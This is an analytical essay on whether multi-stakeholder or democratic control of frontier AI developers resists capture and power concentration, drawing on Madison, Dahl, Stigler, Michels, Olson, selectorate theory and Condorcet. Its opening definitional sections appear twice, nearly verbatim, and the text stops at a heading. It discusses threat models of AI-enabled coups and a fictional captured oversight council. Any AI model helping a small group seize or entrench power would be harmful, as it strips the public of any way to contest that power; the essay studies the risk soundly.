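# Does democratic governance hold up against concentration of power? The debate over multi-stakeholder control of AI developers

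## What concentration of power, capture and polyarchy mean

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. At each company, a small number of people make the final decisions on what to train, how fast to go, what to test before release and whom to sell to. They are directors, founders, large shareholders and, at Anthropic, the trustees of an outside trust that elects a majority of the board. Critics want larger and more varied bodies to replace or at least check these people. Whether that would help depends on whether a governing body becomes harder to take over as it gains members and as those members differ more from one another, which is an old question in political science.

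The proposals share a complaint about who controls AI, but little else. *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion piece in Eunews by the campaign group Eumans, objects that a handful of companies and two governments set nearly all the terms on which AI develops. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly, chosen by lot to mirror a population and independent of both the AI companies and national governments. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, by the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026), proposes a council with a much narrower role, in which 100 randomly selected Americans would pick the written principles for AI models that the federal government buys. Distrust of existing institutions contributes to all these proposals. Rose (2026) reports in *Toward Representative AI Governance*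 that nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent for the government to regulate AI, but that they agree on very little about whom to trust with the job.

### Concentration of power

Power is concentrated when a few people can make decisions that bind many others, and those others can neither stop the decisions nor remove the people who make them. A nine-member central bank committee may set interest rates for a whole country, but power over interest rates is not concentrated in this sense if parliament can rewrite the committee's mandate and replace its members.

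Some writers define concentration of power much more narrowly. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* starts from Max Weber's idea of power, roughly an actor's ability to get its way even when others resist, and sets three conditions for an extreme case. AI must enable one actor or a small group to gain the power; they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people; and the result must entrench itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company whose board no outsider can overrule meets the plain definition but falls far short of the extreme one. A good deal of the misunderstanding in this debate comes from switching between the two definitions.

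The phrase also covers at least three different situations. The most ordinary is power inside one company, where whoever controls the board has lawful authority over a system on which many outsiders depend. Nobody has to plan this, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes power concentration as a systemic risk, one that arises as AI spreads through society without any single actor intending it. Stead and Hobbs cite figures showing that the supply chain is concentrated too: Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These market shares measure concentration among companies, not how many people make the decisions inside each one.

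Power could also concentrate in one government, which might take command of the developers in its territory or combine AI with its security services to repress its citizens. Or a small group could use AI to seize control of a state or another institution. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* identifies leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to try.

A reform that addresses one of these situations can worsen another. For example, putting a single ministry in charge of every developer would end control by founders and shareholders, but it would concentrate that control in one government.

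### Capture

Capture is the process by which a body set up to serve a wide group comes to serve a narrow one. The idea goes back to *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, although the phrase "regulatory capture" appears nowhere in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and has it run for its own benefit. He rejected the view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. Because the state can coerce, it can offer an industry things that no market can: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on substitute products, and enforced prices. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed one new trunk line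 since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's example is less clear-cut than his thesis. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, which had begun to take short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a 14,000-pound load on a truck that served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on one that served two or more stations and so competed with the railway. Stigler found that states set looser limits where farms had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so that trucks threatened the railways less) and where more of the roads had good surfaces. Together these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel ones. This looks to me more like a contest among railways, farmers and people who cared about the roads than like one industry obtaining the regulation it wanted.

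## What concentration of power, capture and polyarchy mean

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI systems. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. At each, a small number of people make the final decisions about what to train, how fast to go, what to test before release and whom to sell to. They are directors, founders, large shareholders and, at Anthropic, the trustees of an outside trust that elects a majority of the board. Critics want larger and more varied bodies to replace or at least check them. Whether that would help depends on whether a governing body becomes harder to take over as it gains members and as those members differ more from one another, which is an old question in political science.

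In *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion piece in Eunews, the campaign group Eumans complains that a handful of companies and two governments set nearly all the terms on which AI develops. The proposals share that complaint but little else. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly, chosen by lot to mirror a population and independent of both the AI companies and national governments. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) makes a much narrower proposal, for a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would pick the written principles for AI models that the federal government buys. Distrust of the existing institutions feeds all these proposals. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) reports that nearly eight in ten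 Americans think it urgent for the government to regulate AI, but that Americans agree on very little about whom to trust with the job.

### Concentration of power

Power is concentrated when a few people can make decisions that bind many others, and the others can neither stop those few people nor remove them. A central bank's nine-member committee may set an interest rate for a whole country, but if parliament can rewrite the committee's mandate and replace its members, power over interest rates is not concentrated in this sense.

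In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs propose a much narrower definition. They start from Max Weber's idea of power, roughly an actor's ability to get its way even when others resist, and call its concentration extreme when three conditions hold. AI must enable one actor or a small group to gain the power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must entrench itself so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company whose board no outsider can overrule meets the plain definition but falls far short of the extreme one.

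The phrase also covers at least three situations. The most ordinary is power inside one company, where whoever controls the board has lawful authority over a system that many outsiders depend on. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes power concentration as a systemic risk, one that arises as AI spreads through society without any single actor intending it. Stead and Hobbs cite figures for the supply chain: Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These shares measure concentration among companies, not how many people make the decisions inside each one.

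Power can also become concentrated in one government, which might take control of the developers in its territory or use AI and its security services to repress its citizens. A small group might also use AI to seize control of a state or another institution. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to try.

A remedy for one of these situations can cause another. Putting a single ministry in charge of every developer would end control by founders and shareholders, but it would concentrate that control in one government.

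### Capture

Capture is the process by which a body set up to serve a wide group comes to serve a narrow one. The idea goes back to *The theory of economic regulation*, a 1971 article by the University of Chicago economist George Stigler. The phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*. Stigler argued against the view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. He wrote that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it most. Because the state can coerce, it can offer things that no market can: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, curbs on substitute products, and enforced prices. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed one new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

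Stigler's worked example gives his thesis only equivocal support. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, which had begun to take short-haul freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a 14,000-pound load on a truck that served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on one that served two or more stations and so competed with the railway. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farms had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so that trucks threatened the railways less) and where more of the roads had good surfaces. Together these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel ones. That pattern fits a contest among railways, farmers and people who cared about the roads better than it fits regulation acquired by one industry. A critic writing in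 ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five weaknesses in the article, and gives its famous sentence about industries acquiring regulation as the main example.

The account of why a small group so often beats a large one has lasted better. Stigler put the cost of American oil import quotas at $5 billion a year or more. That was about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans, too little to give most of them a reason to write to a congressman, while the refiners had every reason to hire lobbyists. Another essay, from ProMarket (2021), traces this argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who held that a compact group of producers can more easily get its members to share the cost of lobbying, campaign money and jobs for retired politicians. Stigler also thought that voters would have rejected the quotas in a direct and informed vote. He argued that industries get their way because it is impractical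 for citizens to vote on every issue, so they must leave wide discretion to representatives.

A narrow group can capture a governing body in three ways. The most obvious is payment, as when a building inspector goes easy on a contractor who has hinted at a job for him after he retires. The group can also fill the seats, as when taxi owners hold most of the places on the committee that issues a town's taxi licences. Or it can make the body depend on it for money or information. For example, the residents of a block of flats may elect their committee fairly, but the committee may still buy a boiler it doesn't need if the only person who inspected the old one sells boilers.

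Dependence is easy to miss because nobody breaks a rule and the membership doesn't change. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional case in which the US government puts all American AI development under an Oversight Council and gives a company called Apex three of the nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers, and by the 2030s the council's decisions increasingly favour Apex. The story isn't evidence of how likely this is, but it shows how counting seats could mislead people about who controls the council.

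### Polyarchy

In *Polyarchy* (1971), the political scientist Robert Dahl reserved the word "democracy" for an ideal system that is completely, or almost completely, responsive to all its citizens as political equals. He compared this ideal to a perfect vacuum, a limit against which one can measure real cases. He thought that no large country had reached it, and that using one word for both the ideal and actual governments led to confusion and pointless quarrels. He called the actual governments that come closest "polyarchies", from the Greek for rule by many.

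Citizens of such a country must be able to form preferences, to express them, and to have the government weigh them equally. In a large population, Dahl argued, that takes at least eight guarantees:

1. freedom to form and join organisations
2. freedom of expression
3. the right to vote
4. eligibility for public office
5. the right of political leaders to compete for support and votes
6. alternative sources of information
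7. free and fair elections
8. institutions that make government policy depend on votes and other expressions of preference

He then sorted regimes along two dimensions. Contestation is the extent to which opponents may openly challenge the government. Inclusiveness is the share of the population with a right to take part. Either can be high without the other. By the end of the eighteenth century, Britain had vigorous contestation but a very small electorate, while the Soviet Union gave every adult a vote and permitted almost no opposition. Dahl called a regime with contestation alone a competitive oligarchy, one with inclusiveness alone an inclusive hegemony, and one with neither a closed hegemony. Polyarchies are high in both. He counted about two dozen of them among the 140 nominally independent countries of 1969.

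Dahl added that a right to participate loses most of its value where nobody has a right to oppose. He made this argument only about national governments, though he observed that in many countries business firms offer fewer openings for participation and opposition than trade unions do, and unions fewer than town governments. The law scholars Cohen and Suzor (2024) apply the idea of contestation to firms in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*. They note that Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model Claude. In such company-run exercises, the company chooses the questions and keeps the right to judge which recommendations are feasible. A developer that consulted ten million people on those terms would still resemble an inclusive hegemony. Cohen and Suzor think that outsiders need three things before they can contest a company's decisions: the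 ability to organise, a separation of powers, and information from independent sources.

### Kinds of body, and what they may do

Bodies that might govern an AI developer differ first in whether they represent persons, interested groups or states. Members of a democratic body are chosen by an equal vote or by a lottery in which everyone has an equal chance. A multi-stakeholder body divides its seats or votes among kinds of interested group, such as firms, governments, experts and civil society, so twenty companies may have as much weight as a federation that represents millions of consumers. In an intergovernmental body, governments choose the delegates, and a delegate from a polyarchy may have the same vote as one from a closed hegemony.

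Norway provides an example close to the multi-stakeholder model. In *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale*, Dahl (1984) recalled the political scientist Stein Rokkan's description of the Norwegian cabinet as one of four units at a bargaining table, along with labour, business and farmers. Rokkan's summary was "Votes Count but Resources Decide". Dahl granted that the system had great practical advantages, but it bothered him. He held that a parliament delegates authority when it gives a task to an agency it can control, but that citizens and their representatives alienate authority when they can no longer control the organisations that decide.

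AI also makes it harder to decide who should be represented. Cohen and Suzor define public stakeholders as people and groups outside the firm who depend on its products, are affected by them or have an interest in their use. For a general-purpose model, that could include nearly anyone, and the group grows with each new use.

The kind of body settles less than the powers it holds. There are four to look for:

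- The power to appoint and remove the people who run the company. Anthropic's outside trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has a share of this power through its election of directors.
- The power to see information, such as test results, training plans and incident reports, before the company has selected from it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and Eunews reports that Anthropic committed to this at once.
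- The power to veto a decision, for instance the release of a model.
- The power to change the rules: the charter, the voting thresholds, the list of who may sit.

Unlike a power to advise, powers to appoint, veto or give orders are binding. Access to information is not binding by itself, but a body that sees only what the company shows it will rarely know when to use its veto. Anyone who can change the rules can also abolish the veto.

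The list can be applied to Frazier's council. Its 100 members would serve two-year terms and select three sets of principles, or "constitutions", from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and the public. They would not appoint anyone at the companies. A developer could decline all three constitutions and give up the federal contracts that required them, though Frazier expects few to forgo the money. Random selection makes it hard to fill the seats with friends, but members would still depend for information on the government and industry experts who compiled their training materials and on the federal centre for AI standards that analysed the submissions.

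### Two senses of scale

People who ask whether democratic control "scales" may be asking whether it still works when the governing body has more members and more kinds of group, or when the power that body governs is greater.

Dahl's lecture lists what happened when democracy moved from the city-state to the nation-state. Representation became unavoidable, each citizen could take part in fewer ways, and diversity and conflict grew. He suggested calculating how long a discussion takes by multiplying the number of messages by the time each one takes. At ten minutes a speaker, a board of nine can hear all its members in an hour and a half. A council of 100 needs nearly 17 hours, and an assembly of 10,000 would sit day and night for about ten weeks. Adding members therefore increases the number of people an outsider must win over, but it also changes how the body works, because most members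 will spend most of the time listening.

The amount of power is a separate matter. 80,000 Hours points out that no company today earns as much as 1% of world output, and that existing checks and balances developed among actors with much more equal capabilities, in a world that runs on human labour. Stead and Hobbs observe that heads of state rely on generals and senior officials, and company leaders rely on boards and executives, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Dahl argued that the more a government would lose by suppressing its opponents than by tolerating them, the better the chance of a competitive regime. Advanced AI might reduce what a government would lose by suppression, which would make the job harder for a body of any size.

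So evidence about how a body's size affects its resistance to capture may not apply to bodies with much more power. If a licensing board of thirty proves harder to bribe than a board of five, that is evidence about boards that award licences of modest value and can be overruled by a court or legislature. It doesn't show how thirty people would fare governing a company that could do without most of the people who now keep it in check.

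## The case that larger and more varied bodies resist capture

### Madison's large republic

The best-known argument that size protects a government comes from James Madison's *The Federalist 10* (1787), one of a series of newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the proposed American constitution. Madison argued that a union of states would cope better with "faction" than any single state could. He defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who act together from a shared passion or interest that conflicts with the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community.

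Madison argued that a government could remove the causes of faction only by abolishing liberty, which would be worse than faction itself, or by giving everyone the same opinions and interests, which is impossible, partly because people own different kinds and amounts of property. A constitution can therefore only limit the damage. The majority can outvote a minority faction, though that faction may still obstruct the government. But a majority faction can use its votes to sacrifice everyone else's interests. The constitution must therefore either prevent a majority from sharing a motive to do so or prevent its members from acting on that motive together.

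Madison argued that a larger society contains more parties and interests, so a majority is less likely to want the same unjust thing. If there are three interests of equal size, any two can form a majority, but if there are 30, it takes 16. He also thought that if a majority did share a bad motive, its members would find it harder in a larger society to discover how many they were and act together. Madison added that people who know their purpose is dishonourable distrust one another, and that this distrust grows with the number whose agreement they need.

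That last effect could be strong. Suppose that each person who hears of a scheme has a 5% chance of exposing it, whatever the others do. A scheme that needs five members of a nine-member board then has a 23% chance of exposure, while one that needs 51 members of a 101-member council has a 93% chance.

Madison's argument is of limited use for governing a company, for two reasons. The first is that he was writing about the size of the society, not the size of the assembly. He thought that even a small republic needs enough representatives to guard against "the cabals of a few", and that even a large one must limit their number to avoid "the confusion of a multitude". He favored more voters per representative, because candidates find it harder to trick or bribe a large electorate, but he thought that with too many voters, representatives would know too little about local circumstances.

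Madison also worried mainly about majorities, whereas capture is usually the work of a minority. He thought regular votes would defeat minorities. Stigler's example of oil refiners, who kept their import quotas at everyone else's expense, suggests otherwise. So Madison's point about outvoting applies to capture only if the majority is paying attention. His point about distrust still applies, because anyone who wants to corrupt a large body has to let more people in on the secret.

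In *The Federalist 51* (1788), which Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written, Madison added rivalry between offices as a safeguard. He argued that the members of each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and should not depend on them for their pay. They would then have the means and the personal motive to resist when another branch tried to take their powers. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He also considered protecting minorities through an authority independent of society, such as a hereditary or self-appointed one, but called this a precarious security because such an authority might side with the oppressors or turn against everybody. A company trust whose trustees choose their own successors is open to the same objection.

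### Dahl's New Haven

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl looked for dispersed power in New Haven, Connecticut, a city of about 160,000 people. A few years earlier, the sociologist Floyd Hunter had concluded, largely from asking well-placed people who was powerful, that a handful of business leaders dominated Atlanta. Dahl thought a reputation for power proved little, so he traced decisions instead. *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of Dahl's book, describes how he used interviews and public records to identify every person who took part in decisions about party nominations, urban redevelopment and public education between 1955 and 1959.

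Different people led in each area. The main exception was the mayor, Richard Lee, whose coalition linked them. The city's social and business elites were also largely separate. Only 24 people appeared on both the list of 231 families from the debutante balls and the list of 238 leading businesspeople and property owners. Dahl found plenty of inequality in wealth, social standing, popularity and control over jobs, but no group had the advantage in all of these, a pattern he called "dispersed inequalities". This is the core of pluralism, the view that many competing groups share power. Clarence Stone (2009), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, explains that pluralists feared deadlock more than domination. They thought overall control was difficult because wealth, technical expertise and popularity each favoured a different part of society.

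The sociologist G. William Domhoff, in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, disputes nearly all of this, drawing partly on Dahl's interview transcripts, which Dahl let him see. Domhoff replaced the debutante list with the membership of three social clubs, roughly 1,350 families, and mapped the local firms that shared directors. Of the 319 directors and law partners in that network, 56% belonged to at least one of the clubs, as did 24 of the 25 directors of the city's largest bank. An employee of the redevelopment agency had told one of Dahl's assistants that nothing happened in New Haven without that bank's support.

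Overlapping memberships show that the business elite was close-knit, but not that it ran the schools or picked the candidates. Domhoff has stronger evidence on redevelopment, where he found a Yale trustee lobbying for federal money and a Chamber of Commerce fully behind the programme. Different people may still have led in different areas, with business getting its way in the one it cared about most. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz raised another difficulty in 1962. A researcher who studies only decisions will miss the issues that powerful people have kept off the agenda.

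Even on Dahl's reading, New Haven was protected because different groups held different resources. A council with seats for ten kinds of group would lack that protection if nine of them relied on the tenth for money or information.

### Selectorate theory

Selectorate theory is an attempt to explain why a leader would serve the many without assuming that she wants to. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues, 2003) contains its fullest statement. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest set of people whose support she needs to stay in office. She can spend her budget on private goods that go only to her supporters, such as contracts, jobs and bribes, or on public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water and honest courts.

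Suppose a leader has 100 units to spend, and spending it all on clean water would be worth 2 units to each resident. If she needs five supporters, she can pay them 20 each, and they will prefer the money to the water. If she needs 500, she can pay them only 0.2 each, and they will prefer the water. At 50 supporters, each would get 2 units either way. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, use the same reasoning with $1,000, a public good worth $20 a head and a coalition of either 10 or 100. Even a selfish leader with a large coalition provides public goods, because they are the cheapest way to keep her job.

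A larger selectorate, by contrast, makes supporters more loyal to the leader. A supporter who helps a rival take over can't be sure of a place in the rival's coalition afterwards. In the model, her chance is the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If the coalition has five members and the selectorate ten, a defector has an even chance of keeping her privileges. If the selectorate grows to 1,000, her chance falls to 1 in 200, so she will stay loyal for much less than the rival offers, and the leader can keep the difference. The theory therefore predicts that leaders will like rigged elections with universal suffrage, which combine a huge selectorate with a tiny winning coalition.

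Requiring more people to consent to a council decision should make favours a less effective way to win it. But enlarging the pool from which the chair can choose allies, while the chair still needs only five, should make those five more obedient.

The real coalition can also be much smaller than the official one. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, describe Indian constituencies where a local patron could deliver a bloc of votes, so party leaders had to satisfy a few patrons rather than many voters. They cite Boss Tweed's New York and Mayor Daley's Chicago as similar cases. Electoral rules can shrink the coalition too. *Building Blocks of Politics*, an overview of the theory on the forum LessWrong, quotes the theorists' example of a two-party parliament elected by district. The prime minister needs half of the legislators, and each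 legislator needs about half of the voters in one district, so the support of a quarter of the electorate is enough.

### Testing the theory on countries

The 2003 book supported the theory with many statistical comparisons between countries. These seemed to show that countries with larger winning coalitions had more civil liberties, better health and faster economic growth, even after controlling for how democratic each country was.

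In "Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival" (2008), Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone found a serious mistake in the method used in *The Logic of Political Survival*. Countries with large winning coalitions are mostly democracies (the correlation is about 0.8), so a good test has to separate coalition size from everything else that democracies have in common. The book first used the sizes of the coalition and the selectorate to predict each country's democracy score, then controlled only for the part of the score that this prediction missed. Everything that coalition size and democracy shared therefore counted as an effect of coalition size, as if the analysis had left democracy out.

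Clarke and Stone reran the tests with the actual democracy scores. Of 70 estimated effects, 28 were no longer statistically significant and another five were significant in the opposite direction. The faulty method had exaggerated 64 of the 70. For government spending, which should rise with coalition size under the theory, the estimate went from 2.32 to −4.47. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions add nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy was more than four times too high.

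Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) defended their theory in the same issue of the journal. *Retesting Selectorate Theory* accepted the criticism of the method but not the conclusion. Its new tests dropped the faulty step and controlled for the elements of democracy other than coalition size. Coalition size had the predicted, statistically significant effect on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits, and it explained more of the variation than those other elements did for 25 of them.

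The two sides disagree partly about what to control for, and the data do little to settle the question. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reported in 2001 that their coalition measure and the standard democracy measure were almost perfectly correlated (0.9995) among the most and least democratic countries. Only the mixed regimes in between, where the correlation was 0.63, can do much to distinguish the two. The early measure was also very crude, with only five possible values for coalition size and three for the selectorate. Gallagher and Hanson argue in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* that it was flawed, and that the concepts are hard to apply to autocracies in which no formal rules govern who takes power.

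The more recent *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) introduces a better measure, built from V-Dem, a large database on political institutions. The paper compares it with eight common indicators of regime type across 30 measures of government policy. The new measure generally did better, including among democracies alone and among non-democracies alone. This is the best evidence for the theory so far, although it comes from two of the theory's inventors. It also concerns national governments, whose coalitions range from a ruling clan to tens of millions of voters. Finding out whether the same forces operate between a board of nine and a board of ninety would take models and records of smaller bodies, including the vote-buying models discussed later.

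### The Condorcet jury theorem

A body can also make bad decisions by misjudging the facts, even if no one has corrupted it. The case for larger bodies here rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785.

The theorem assumes a choice between two options, one of which is correct, and members who vote independently, each with the same chance *p* of choosing correctly. If *p* is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the body grows. With three members who are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. For any odd number of members *n*, the majority's chance of being right is the sum of C(*n*,*k*) × *p*^*k*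 × (1−*p*)^(*n*−*k*) for every *k* from (*n*+1)/2 to *n*, where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* members out of *n*.

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each member is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 members is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. Larger groups do worse if members are usually wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 25% of the time and a majority of 101 only 2%.

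Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If all 101 members follow the same expert briefing, and the briefing is right 60% of the time, so is the council. In a milder and more realistic case, each member is right 65% of the time on four questions out of five, but only 40% of the time on the fifth, because they have all read the same misleading report. Each member is still right 60% of the time on average, but a large council will get about one question in five wrong, however many people join it.

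Pressure does even more harm. Suppose an outsider controls about a fifth of the votes and always casts them for the wrong option, while each other member votes independently and is right 60% of the time.

| How members vote | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | 75% | 98% |
| A shared report misleads them on one question in five | 73% | 80% |
| An outsider controls 2 of the 11, or 20 of the 101 | 48% | 34% |

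In the last row, the larger council does worse. The independent members of a small body sometimes get lucky and outvote the controlled bloc, but in a large body luck averages out. If independent members are right 60% of the time, the tipping point is one sixth of the votes. When the outsider controls more than that, adding members in the same proportions eventually makes the wrong decision almost certain. A sixth of 101 seats is harder to control than a sixth of 11, but someone who can influence many members at once, for instance by writing the report they all read, needs little or no extra effort for each additional member.

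### Landemore's argument from cognitive diversity

Condorcet's voters never talk to each other, but Hélène Landemore argued in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that large and varied groups have an advantage when their members do. One of her illustrations is the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a juror who grew up in a slum can explain how people hold a switchblade, and another notices the marks glasses have left on a witness's nose. Neither juror is the cleverest in the room, but each contributes something the others lack.

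She relied on a model that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In the model, computer agents search for the highest value on a ring of 2,000 points. Each agent has three step lengths, between 1 and 12. It moves whenever one of its steps lands on a higher value and gets stuck when none does. Members of a group take turns searching from the best point found so far, and the group stops only when no member can improve on it. On average, ten agents drawn at random did better than the ten that had scored highest alone. The high scorers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places.

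Landemore then added that because nobody knows which problems a government will face, nobody can pick in advance the people whose outlooks will be useful. The simplest way to include more outlooks is to include more people. Where a group has to stay small enough to deliberate, a lottery preserves more of that variety than an election or selecting the best-qualified people. If this is right, a panel of the most accomplished machine-learning researchers could share a blind spot that a few nurses, teachers and electricians would not have.

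Hong and Page also proved a theorem, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability", but in 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that its assumptions very nearly contain its conclusion. One assumption is that whenever the search gets stuck short of the best answer, some agent in the pool can improve on the result. A large enough random group will therefore include all the agents it needs and is certain to reach the best answer. The top performers, however, are drawn from such a large pool that they are in effect copies of one agent. Thompson's criticism means that the theorem can't establish that varied groups of people solve problems better, though they still might.

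Hong and Page's assumption that all agents agree on which points are higher matters more for capture. Their agents differ only in how they search, so each one always recognises an improvement when another finds it. Landemore accepts that her argument needs some shared standard of better and worse answers. That is reasonable when a council is asking whether a safety test would detect a dangerous fault. It is much less reasonable when the council is deciding how much risk the public should bear for the sake of a company's revenue, because an investor and a neighbour of the data centre may rank the options in opposite orders.

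Madison, by contrast, counted on people's differing interests to keep them from combining against the rest. A council therefore can't have the full benefit of both arguments on the same question. The more its members' interests conflict, the harder it is for a faction to assemble a majority, but the less reason each member has to share what she knows or believe what the others tell her.

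## The case that large bodies come to be run by a few

Madison wanted a large republic, but he distrusted large legislatures. In *Federalist No. 58* (1788) he warned that the more members an assembly has, "the fewer will be the men who will in fact direct their proceedings". He thought that passion increasingly overrides reason as an assembly grows, and that a larger share of its members are poorly informed and easily led by a skilful speaker. In *Federalist No. 55* (1788) he granted that sixty or seventy men deserve more trust than six or seven. But he denied that six or seven hundred would deserve proportionally more, and he thought that at six or seven thousand the argument for greater numbers would reverse.

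If a few members direct a large body, the others offer much less protection against capture than they seem to. In the earlier example, a corrupt scheme that needed 51 votes on a 101-member council had a 93% chance of exposure. But if the council in practice follows its six officers, a schemer needs to approach only those six, and the chance of exposure drops to 26%.

### Michels's iron law of oligarchy

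The sociologist Robert Michels turned this suspicion into a general theory. According to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), he drew mainly on the German Social Democrats, the first socialist party with a million members, in which he had been active from 1902 to 1907. If a few people came to run even a party committed to equality, other organisations were unlikely to avoid it. In *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, Michels describes a chain of causes that begins with size.

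Ten thousand members can't meet often or settle every dispute themselves, so they appoint delegates. At first they control these delegates closely. In the early leagues of Italian farm workers, a chief needed four-fifths of the votes to win election, and he needed written authority signed by every member to negotiate over wages. The leagues also opened their accounts to all, partly so that any member could learn bookkeeping and take over. Many early English trade unions chose delegates by rotation or by lot.

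As the work grew more complicated, members wanted delegates who could speak well and who understood law and finance, so they stopped choosing them by rotation or lottery. The delegates then learned things from the work that the members, who had other jobs, could not. Michels thought members of parliament were especially good at running meetings. They knew when to propose a motion, how to word a question ambiguously and how to keep a disputed point from coming up.

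Officials use these advantages to stay in office. The members can dismiss them but have nobody ready to replace them, and the officials know it. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in the Italian chamber resigned because they disagreed with the party's rank and file about a general strike. Voters re-elected all but three. Michels regarded such resignations as displays of power, in which a leader appears to submit to the members while reminding them that they can't manage without him. He summed up the theory as "Who says organization, says oligarchy" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of*).

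"Law" is too strong a word, because Michels gathered stories that fitted his theory and did not systematically compare large organisations with small ones. Jacobin's critic accepts a weaker version, that large parties tend to fall under the control of their professional staff. The last step in Michels's argument looks the least certain, because skill makes an official hard to replace only while few others have it. Michels reported that of 141 students at the party's training school in Berlin, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found jobs in it straight after the course and 40 went back to manual work. He thought that such schools created a caste of leaders, but they could equally have given the 40 manual workers the skills to challenge those leaders.

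The theory is also relevant to assemblies chosen by lot. Members who serve only once can't entrench themselves, but the permanent staff who write the briefings and draft the questions can become skilled and indispensable in the way Michels described.

### Olson's logic of collective action

Michels explained why officials gain power over members. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why so few members try to stop this, and why small outside groups put more pressure on an organisation than large groups do.

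Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $20 million each and benefit 20 million people by $10 each. The public would gain $200 million and the companies would lose $100 million, so the rule is worth having. Now suppose a $2 million lobbying campaign can shift the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. A company that pays for the whole campaign against the rule saves $4 million on average, twice what it spends. If two million members of the public each gave $1 to a campaign in favour, each dollar would raise the rule's chance of passing by one ten-millionth, which is worth a ten-thousandth of a cent to its donor. Anyone who gives nothing gets the same $10 if the rule passes.

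Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson argued that they do so either by compelling people to contribute, as a union does where membership is a condition of the job, or by offering something that only members receive, such as insurance or a professional journal. His theory is less able to explain why people donate or demonstrate out of conviction. Even so, it weakens Madison's hope that the many interests in a society will balance each other, because some interests never organise.

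The same reasoning applies inside a governing body. A council member who spends a week checking a developer's test results does all the work, while the other members and the public get nearly all the benefit. On a board of five she may suspect that if she doesn't check them, nobody will, but on a council of 500 every member can assume that somebody else is doing it. Olson cited research by John James, who found that in a sample of organisations, the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14.

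### Control of the agenda

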